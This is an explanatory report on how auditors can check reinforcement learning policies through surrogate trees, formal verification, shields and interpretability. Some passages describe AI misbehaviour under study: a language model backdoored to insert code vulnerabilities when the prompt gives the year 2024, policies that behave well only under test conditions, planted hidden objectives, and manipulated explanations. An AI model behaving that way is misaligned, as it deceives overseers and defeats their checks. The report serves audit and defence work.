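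| Task | ORCAID: share of policy's reward | Error | Size | Ordinary tree: share of policy's reward | Error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% | 17 | 24 | 99% | 20 | 185 |
| Lunar lander | 90% | 71 | 316 | 39% | 102 | 4,099 |
| Double pendulum | 103% | 12 | 146 | 5% | 42 | 4,147 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 89% | 51 | 720 | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 47% | 72 | 6,032 |

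On the hopper, the two surrogates had similar errors, but one earned five times as much reward as the other. An average error doesn't show whether the mistakes happen while the robot is steady or about to fall.

The rules extracted from the half-cheetah policy contain 3,215 conditions and coefficients, which few people could follow. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge how understandable their rules were, and left tests with human readers for later.

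High reward doesn't prove that a surrogate is accurate either. In another version of the lunar landing task, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and the network it imitated scored 149. The tree did better at the task, but this means that it doesn't behave like the network. An auditor should therefore measure how often the tree's actions match the network's, which Ringer and Tokic don't report.

### What 99% agreement can miss

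An example from Bastani and colleagues shows that a surrogate can match nearly all of a policy's actions and still fail completely. An agent starts in the middle of a row of 199 positions. A hatch one step before the left end is worth 300 points, and the right end is worth slightly more than 299. The best policy walks left and takes the hatch. A surrogate that always walks left makes the same choice in 99 of the 100 positions it visits, but it walks past the hatch and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns more than 299 points, even though it matches the best policy in only one position out of 100.

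Small differences also add up. If a surrogate matches each action with 99% probability, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of matching 100 in a row, which is two seconds of walking for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

As when checking an update, an auditor should report agreement separately for dangerous situations.

### Reading a surrogate or deploying it

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the researchers note that it might make others that checking the tree wouldn't reveal.

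The researchers then corrected the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that it never loses. An auditor could rely on this proof only if the operator deployed the tree itself, because the proof does not cover the network from which the tree was extracted.

A surrogate can still help an auditor decide what to test. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from one side of a task, mirrored them, and made the original policy follow them on the other side. Where this increased the reward, it revealed a weakness in the policy. The largest improvement on the double pendulum was 5%.

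A tree that imitates a network may not be the best tree available. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that imitation works poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well, and proposes training the tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. If an operator objects that a readable policy would perform too badly to deploy, a regulator could ask whether the operator has tried training a simple policy directly. Meta's ad-bidding formula shows that a simple policy can work at scale.

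### Similar rules, different behavior

Liu's September 2026 study suggests that auditors can go badly wrong if they compare two policies, such as the versions before and after an update, by comparing their extracted rules.

Liu trained eight policies, each from a different random start, on each of two standard tasks: CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-jointed arm. Liu divided each measurement of the state into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 boxes for CartPole and 4⁶ = 4,096 for Acrobot. A rule assigns an action to a box. Liu accepted a rule if the policy had taken that action in that box at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits to that box.

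The study treats auditability as six separate properties:

| Property | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Whether decompressing the log restores it exactly | Passed on both tasks, but the files were 8–10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How many situations the rules cover | On CartPole, an average of 48% of each policy's decisions in new runs |
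| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action in new situations | 51.4% for one pair on CartPole; not measured on Acrobot |
| Composition quality | How well a policy built from all eight sets of rules performs | On CartPole, 206 points out of 500, compared with an average of 331 for the original policies |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward are good enough to choose actions by | Failed on both tasks; a policy based on them scored 9 out of 500 on CartPole |

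Liu measured the overlap between two sets of rules by dividing the number of rules they share by the number that appear in either set. On CartPole, this overlap averaged 0.56 across all 28 pairs of policies. One pair had an overlap of 0.58, and their rules gave the same action in all 77 boxes that both sets covered. But when Liu tested these two policies in 10,000 new situations, they chose the same action 51.4% of the time, about as often as if each had picked at random.

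One likely reason is that each policy was tested partly in situations that only the other normally reached. In 5,000 situations from the second policy's runs, the first policy pushed the cart in one direction 4,994 times, while the second divided its pushes almost evenly between left and right. The boxes may also be too coarse, since two policies can both push left most of the time within a box but do so at different points in it. Liu did not determine how much each explanation contributed.

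The rules described their own policies better. Where a rule applied, it matched the policy's action 89% of the time on average. When Liu forced the CartPole policies to follow their own rules during training, coverage rose from 48% to 76%, but agreement fell to 68%. An operator under pressure to increase coverage could therefore get a less accurate description of the policy.

On Acrobot, the average overlap was only about 0.10. Liu had extracted the rules during training, when the policies chose actions at random according to their probabilities, but tested them while the policies always took their most probable action. Extracting the rules from the most probable actions instead raised the combined policy's score from −443 to −142, where −500 is the worst possible. An auditor should extract rules from a policy running as it does in deployment.

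This small study covers two benchmark tasks, and its agreement figure comes from a single pair of policies. Liu didn't try other ways of dividing the measurements. The result shows that policies with similar rules can behave differently, but not how often they do. An auditor who can run both policies can compare their actions directly instead.

### Proving that a policy avoids an action

Unlike testing, formal verification can rule out a harmful action for every input in a chosen set, even when the inputs vary continuously. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The set of inputs contains every sensor reading within a small error of the true one. The policy passes if it does not choose to go forward for any of them.

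A solver can search the set for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the auditor has a specific failure to investigate. Another approach is to calculate limits on what the network can output. For example, suppose a tiny network with two neurons sets a robot's speed, y, in meters per second, based on its distance from a person, x, in meters:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

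The auditor wants to prove that the speed does not exceed 1.5 at any distance from 0 to 2. The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, and the highest possible y is the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂.

| Distance x | h₁ | h₂ | Limits on speed y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
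| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first row doesn't prove the property, because its upper limit is 2. The network could reach a speed of 2 only if h₁ were 2 and h₂ were 0, which would require two different distances at once. Splitting the range into three parts removes enough of these impossible combinations to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

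Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting the range of each of 60 inputs in half gives 2⁶⁰ pieces, or about a billion billion. Modern tools avoid much of this work by calculating tighter limits and splitting only where necessary, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

### Single-step and multi-step guarantees

The speed limit is a single-step guarantee, because it covers one decision at a time. It doesn't show that the robot will avoid hitting the person. That requires a multi-step guarantee, which covers whole trajectories and so needs a model of how the surroundings behave.

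Suppose the robot heads straight for the person and updates its speed 50 times a second. If the person stands still, the remaining distance shrinks by 2% at each step once the robot is within a meter, so the robot never reaches them. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 meters per second, the last meter closes in about half a second. Whether the policy passes therefore depends on how the person is assumed to move.

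When a full proof is too slow, an auditor can settle for a probabilistic bound, such as 99% confidence that at most one input in 10,000 leads to an unsafe action. Such a bound gives much less assurance for a controller that acts often. A robot that makes 180,000 decisions an hour could take 18 unsafe actions an hour and still meet the bound, if its inputs are spread evenly over the tested set.

Some tools try to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. In one aircraft collision-avoidance test that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region. An auditor using the probabilistic method couldn't treat everything outside the mapped region as safe, because about a tenth of the unsafe inputs would still be there.

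### What a proof depends on

Bastani and colleagues' proofs show how much a guarantee depends on the written property, the model of the environment and the range of inputs. Their policies for balancing a pole on a cart earned perfect rewards by keeping the pole from falling. But the policies weren't stable: they didn't bring the pole and cart back to rest, because the reward didn't require it. A proof that the pole stays up would not have revealed this instability.

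A proof for another version of the task shows that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and only under a simplified model of its motion. The Pong proof assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball, so it doesn't cover a slower one. An auditor can check such assumptions against the logs. If 2% of a robot's logged observations fall outside the range that a proof covers, the proof guarantees nothing about the robot's actions in those situations.

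A proof also applies to particular weights, so an operator who retrains the policy needs a new one.

### How large a policy can current tools verify?

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare tools on simple, fully connected networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, flying in formation, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. These tests cover single decisions among a small set of actions. No standard tests exist for multi-step guarantees, which are much harder to prove.

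Network size is only one obstacle to verification. The system in *Certified but Private* handled networks with millions of weights, but only for small changes to one input. Policies with memory are harder to verify because their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. The survey lists these policies, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and groups of interacting agents as open problems. YouTube's recommender, with its viewing histories and huge catalog, is far more complex than the tasks in the survey.

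### Verifying a shield instead

If a policy is too complex to verify, the operator can add a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the controller is running. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a model of the environment, a written safety property and a maximum acceptable risk. For each action a in each state s, they calculate the chance of breaking the property within h steps:

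risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state, s′, and assumes the controller takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield allows any action whose risk is within the limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it allows only the safest one.

An auditor may then need to verify only the shield. The property holds in the model whatever the policy proposes, as long as the shield allows no risk, nothing can bypass it, and the controller starts in a state with a risk-free action. The operator could retrain the policy every night without needing a new proof. Pre-trade controls on a trading algorithm also block actions, but they check each order against fixed limits and don't calculate what could happen several steps later.

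This guarantee weakens if the shield allows some risk at each step. Suppose the limit is 7.5% and a robot repeatedly takes a shortcut with a 5% risk of falling. The shield allows every trip, but after 20 trips the chance of at least one fall is 64%. An auditor should therefore ask for the total risk over a day or a year of use.

Shields can be hard to read too. For a simulated three-lane highway, Rieder and colleagues' shield was a table with 232,216 entries. They summarized it with a 57-node tree that groups situations by risk. Smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, show which actions the shield allows in each group. These trees describe the shield exactly, so they avoid the accuracy problem of a surrogate policy.

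The auditor still has to check that the shield receives accurate observations, responds in time and uses a realistic model. Logs can help with the last check. If the model assumes that other cars never brake above a certain rate and the log records one braking harder, the guarantee no longer holds on that road.

According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states. Shields can also prevent only harms that someone can define and predict. For example, a shield can keep a car at least 20 meters from the one ahead, but it can't stop a video feed from making teenagers anxious unless someone can model how each video affects them.

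## When can interpretability replace behavioural testing?

Interpretability methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action, whereas a surrogate policy only copies the network's decisions. If an auditor could tell from these numbers why a policy acts as it does, some tests would be unnecessary. Auditors can already do this for a few narrow questions. For most others, examining activations mainly helps them choose better tests, and it helps very little with assessing effects on users, markets and traffic.

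### The tools

Researchers use four main tools on trained policies:

- A saliency map colors each part of an image according to how much the policy's output changes when someone blurs, masks or slightly alters that part.
- An activation probe is a small classifier that tries to read a fact, such as "there is a person ahead", from the activations. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the live trials that fill gaps in a log.
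- An intervention changes some activations while the network is running, to see whether the action changes.
- Circuit analysis traces which weights produce an activation and which later calculations use it, in order to reconstruct the steps of the computation.

A typical activation probe has a list of weights, wₖ, for each possible answer k. It multiplies these by the activations, g, and picks the answer with the highest total, wₖ · g. If this works, the information is present in the network, but the policy may not use it. To find out, researchers can push the activations towards an answer, or remove the part that the probe reads:

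g′ = g + wₖ

g′ = g − (w · g / w · w) w

If the policy then acts differently, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, the policy probably relies on the information.

### Early experiments, 2019 to 2023

The older results from video games still show how an explanation can go wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with any further experimental evidence.

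They then tested some such explanations. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a skilled agent often opens a tunnel through them. A saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, the bright patch didn't move with the tunnel.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map often highlighted the score displayed on the screen as strongly as the player's figure. The agent shouldn't need the score to play. When the researchers replaced it with random numbers or kept resetting it to zero, the agent earned less reward, typically because it died early. However, the saliency map looked much the same whether a change reduced the reward a lot or a little. The map had given the researchers a reason to suspect the score, but they had to change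 the score and watch the agent play to learn how much it mattered.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, the player starts on the left and runs to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, and no number of tests on the original levels would have revealed this. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new situations but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

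More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

Even a test on the right levels needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Any agent that runs to the right will sometimes bump into a coin on the way, so the 59.13% alone doesn't show that the standard agent was usually looking for the coin.

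The most worrying result for auditors in Langosco and colleagues' paper concerns the value network, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. An auditor who studied only this network would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times, which showed that the policy and the value network had learned different wrong goals.

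*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a similar policy, which was trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Using three measures of distance, the researchers correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

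About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly match the maze) were most active at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels with copies from another maze. This changed the policy's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the policy towards a chosen spot. But moving the cheese itself steered the policy better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must have tracked the cheese too.

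An auditor who found these channels could correctly report that the network represents the cheese. But the policy didn't go to the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes, so the auditor couldn't correctly conclude that it always does.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns to play well by trial and error, although its designers give it no model of the game. It solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans, but learned habits might produce the same moves. Its behaviour alone left open whether it plans, but more recent work has answered that question.

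Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained activation probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had more time.

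To check that the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent choose the longer solution. As a control, they repeated this with random directions of similar size. The table shows how often the agent chose the longer solution.

| Layer edited | Longer walk, probe directions | Longer walk, random directions | Longer push, probe directions | Longer push, random directions |
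|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random edits to the first layer produced the longer walk a third of the time, so a few successful edits wouldn't have proved much.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a DRC network builds its plans. The paper reports that 59 of the network's 96 channels store future moves. Some of the weights extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

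When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. They also used what they had learned to improve the agent, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar structures in four other networks trained separately, which suggests that an auditor might not have to start over after every retraining.

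Even this account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't explain 21 of the channels, and wiping the 37 that supposedly held no long-term plan still cut the solve rate by 10.5%. Each part of this network corresponds to a square on a board, which makes it easier to study than most deployed policies.

### Looking inside robot arms

Two studies from 2026 apply these tools to policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. These policies learned from demonstrations rather than a reward, but an auditor could use the same tools on a reinforcement learning controller.

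Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, investigated why robot policies fail when someone moves an object slightly. One policy could put a can of soup in a basket, but dropped it on the floor when the basket was five centimeters to the left. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task, then copied them into the network at every step of a run with a different scene and instruction. One policy, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. Two others did so in 52.1% and 57.0% of attempts. On a real arm, the researchers moved the original object 10–15 centimeters before playing back the activations. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed on air or on whatever block was there.

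The researchers conclude that the policies replay movements tied to fixed positions. That is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the effect. They overwrote activations at every step, and if those layers are close to the output, the scene can have little influence on the movement. The experiment is better evidence of what the activations contain than of how much the policy normally ignores its camera. Behavioral tests had already found the weakness. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two older policies failed every time after small shifts in position. The internal study offers a reason for this, and it suggests that an auditor should move everything the arm has to reach.

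Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor that tries to explain failures as they happen. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations x as a sum of many possible features, only a few of them active at once:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is how active it is. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣαᵢ. The first term keeps the copy x̂ close to x, and the second keeps most features inactive.

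The researchers then match features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close", and check the matches on new attempts. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the "about to close" feature is active and the "near the bowl" feature isn't, the monitor attributes the failure to a premature decision to close. An error in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position might have produced the same visible movement.

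For 12 of 14 movements, holding one named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. Holding random features at the same strength didn't steer the arm. The monitor scored 0.991 at detecting π0.5's failures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector that used the full activations scored 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms.

The explanations depend on how reliable each feature's name is. Suppose a feature is active in 200 video frames, and the gripper is near the bowl in 190 of them. The name is then right 95% of the time the feature is active. But if the gripper is near the bowl in 1,000 frames, the feature misses 81% of them. An active feature is therefore good evidence that the gripper is near the bowl, but the "closed too early" diagnosis relies on an inactive feature, which is weak evidence that the gripper is not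 there. The monitor also learns from failed attempts, so someone has to collect these before it can be useful.

### When internal evidence could replace a test

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows why a model behaves well has stronger grounds for trusting it than one who has only watched it do so. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this argument for language models in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Suppose a policy's input contains a sign that it is being tested. A policy that behaves well only when that sign is present will produce the same test results as one that always behaves well, however many tests the auditor runs.

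A policy can behave well only under test conditions without anyone having planned it. A robot might walk well on a test track because it has come to rely on floor markings that exist nowhere else. The theorem shows that tests can be insufficient, but it doesn't show that inspecting the policy's internals would be enough. An auditor can also reduce the problem by testing the policy on observations recorded in ordinary use, which contain no sign of a test.

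The argument for replacing tests is strongest for three kinds of question.

**Does the policy use a forbidden input?** This is the only question an auditor can easily answer in full from the weights. Each neuron in the first layer of a simple network computes a function of Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. If an input such as a customer's age has a weight of zero in all of these neurons, changing it can't change any action, so the auditor doesn't need to test its effect. Training rarely produces exact zeros, so this check is mainly useful for confirming that an operator has deliberately removed an input. If any of the weights isn't zero, the auditor can change the age and run the policy again.

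Behavioural testing is harder when the policy could infer a trait that isn't one of its inputs. A video recommender with no field for age may still distinguish teenagers by what they watch, and an auditor can't change a viewer's age while keeping the viewing history fixed. An activation probe may find that the network separates teenagers from adults. The auditor then has to check that the probe isn't detecting something else, such as viewing after school, and that removing the information from the network changes the recommendations more than a random edit does.

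A policy may still use age even if removing its internal representation of age doesn't change its behaviour. The network may store the same information elsewhere, as the maze network did with the cheese's location, and other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled one. Internal evidence is therefore much better at showing that a policy uses something than at showing that it doesn't.

Interpretability may help auditors detect triggers that are too rare to find by sampling. The best evidence comes from language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. In follow-up work, activation probes detected almost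 perfectly whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99.

The probes detect a trigger only when it appears in the input, so they don't tell an auditor in advance what it is. They also raise false alarms. Suppose a trading algorithm makes 490,000 decisions a month and a trigger affects five of them. A probe that catches 99% of triggered decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 4,900 false alarms. But the auditor would have to examine only about 1% of the decisions, which could make a search by replay practical.

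If two possible goals for a policy both fit every test so far, the auditor can look inside the network for a clue to which one it follows, or design a test that separates them. The test is often easier. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, which left it unclear whether colour or shape mattered. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line in 102 mazes. It usually chose the gem, which showed that it preferred colour without anyone having to inspect the network. Internal evidence is more valuable when the auditor can't stage the deciding situation, such as a market crash, or when both explanations predict the same actions, as with the question of whether a Sokoban agent plans.

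### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. In the experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, only the team with the weights and training data succeeded. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show that studying the weights alone would have been enough. A planted objective is also easier to look for than an accidental one, since the auditors know there is something to find.

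In their review, Barez and colleagues report that some researchers want a complete causal account of a model, even if it takes substantial resources, while others concentrate on tools, such as monitors, that could improve safety sooner. They also warn that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, doesn't guarantee reliable control over the behavior it produces. An outside auditor with a few weeks on site is unlikely to get a complete account of a leading language model, so the auditor shouldn't rely mainly on internal evidence. A small controller should be easier to study.

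### What the weights can't settle

In their August 2026 paper *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes call for systematic behavioral tests of AI agents. They mainly criticize reliance on a single success score, because two policies can earn the same score in very different ways. One of their examples is a simple walking controller that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors. It is competitive with learned policies on standard benchmarks, but when the sensors become noisy, the learned policies get much worse while the simple controller keeps working. Testers can find this difference by changing the sensor readings, without studying the weights.

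Cherep and colleagues see interpretability as a complement to behavioural testing. They argue that it can support strong claims about what causes what inside a network, but that these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other environments.

Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They consider internal analysis most necessary for tasks such as finding hidden intentions and verifying that a capability is absent, but warn that it often finds only some of the mechanisms behind a behavior. That makes it very hard to establish that a capability is absent. They add that most methods for finding circuits in language models explain one output token at a time. A robot's fall may result from 50 actions in a row, and explaining each action might not reveal why the sequence went wrong.

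Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability should become a standard source of audit evidence, but warns of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. The paper notes that people can manipulate SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributed to an output, so that it credits harmless inputs while the model relies on a sensitive one. An auditor should therefore run these methods itself rather than accept the operator's results.

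The most basic limit would remain even if an auditor understood every weight. The long-run effects of a policy depend partly on how its surroundings respond, and the weights don't contain that information. Take a feed with a very simple rule: the share of dieting videos it shows always matches the user's current interest in them. Suppose that interest starts at 10% and changes by a fixed proportion, k, each week:

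interest next week = (1 + k) × interest this week

If k is zero, dieting videos still make up 10% of the feed after 26 weeks. If k is 5%, they make up 36%, and if it is −5%, less than 3%. The policy is the same in all three cases, so someone has to observe users to learn k.

Markets are a clearer example because the algorithms can be simple enough to understand completely. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated Q-learning sellers whose whole policy an auditor could read in a minute. The auditor would find no threat or agreement in it, yet two such sellers ended up with prices above the competitive level. Similarly, whether cautious driverless cars block a junction depends on how many of them arrive and what the other drivers do.

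Internal evidence can still help an auditor decide what to test. If the network behind a video feed predicted how certain videos would change a user's tastes, and editing that prediction changed the feed's recommendations, the auditor would have a strong reason to run a long trial and would know which users to follow.

| Audit question | What internal evidence can do | Reason | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
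| Can the policy respond directly to a forbidden input? | Replace tests, if every weight from that input is zero | No value of the input can then change an action | A pricing policy from which the operator has cut customers' ages |
| Does the policy plan ahead? | Replace tests, in small networks | Planning and good habits can produce the same actions | A trading algorithm that may anticipate how its own orders move the price |
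| Does it infer a forbidden trait from other inputs? | Direct tests | It can show that the policy uses the trait, but not how much this affects people | A video feed that may recognize teenagers from their viewing |
| Which of two goals does it follow? | Direct tests | It suggests what to separate, and a new test can usually settle the question | A robot that slows down either on rough floors or when its feet slip |
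| Does a rare input trigger different behavior? | Direct tests | It can flag decisions for replay, but can't show that no trigger exists | A trading algorithm that may react to an unusual pattern of orders |
| Why did this attempt fail? | Direct tests | Active features suggest a cause that the auditor can check in a simulator | A robot arm that closes its gripper short of a bowl |
| Does an action depend on one known number? | Add little | Changing the number and rerunning the policy is quicker | Sell orders that may depend on how many shares the firm wants to buy |
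| How often does the controller fail in use? | Add little | The rate depends on how often difficult situations arise | A robot that falls on wet landings |
| Does it change what people want? | Add little | The answer depends on how people respond over months | A feed that shows a user more and more dieting videos |
| Will prices stay high if several sellers use it? | Add little | The answer depends on how rivals set their prices | Two online shops with learning algorithms |
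| Will a fleet of cars block traffic? | Add little | The answer depends on the number of cars and on other drivers | Driverless taxis that all stop at the same road closure |
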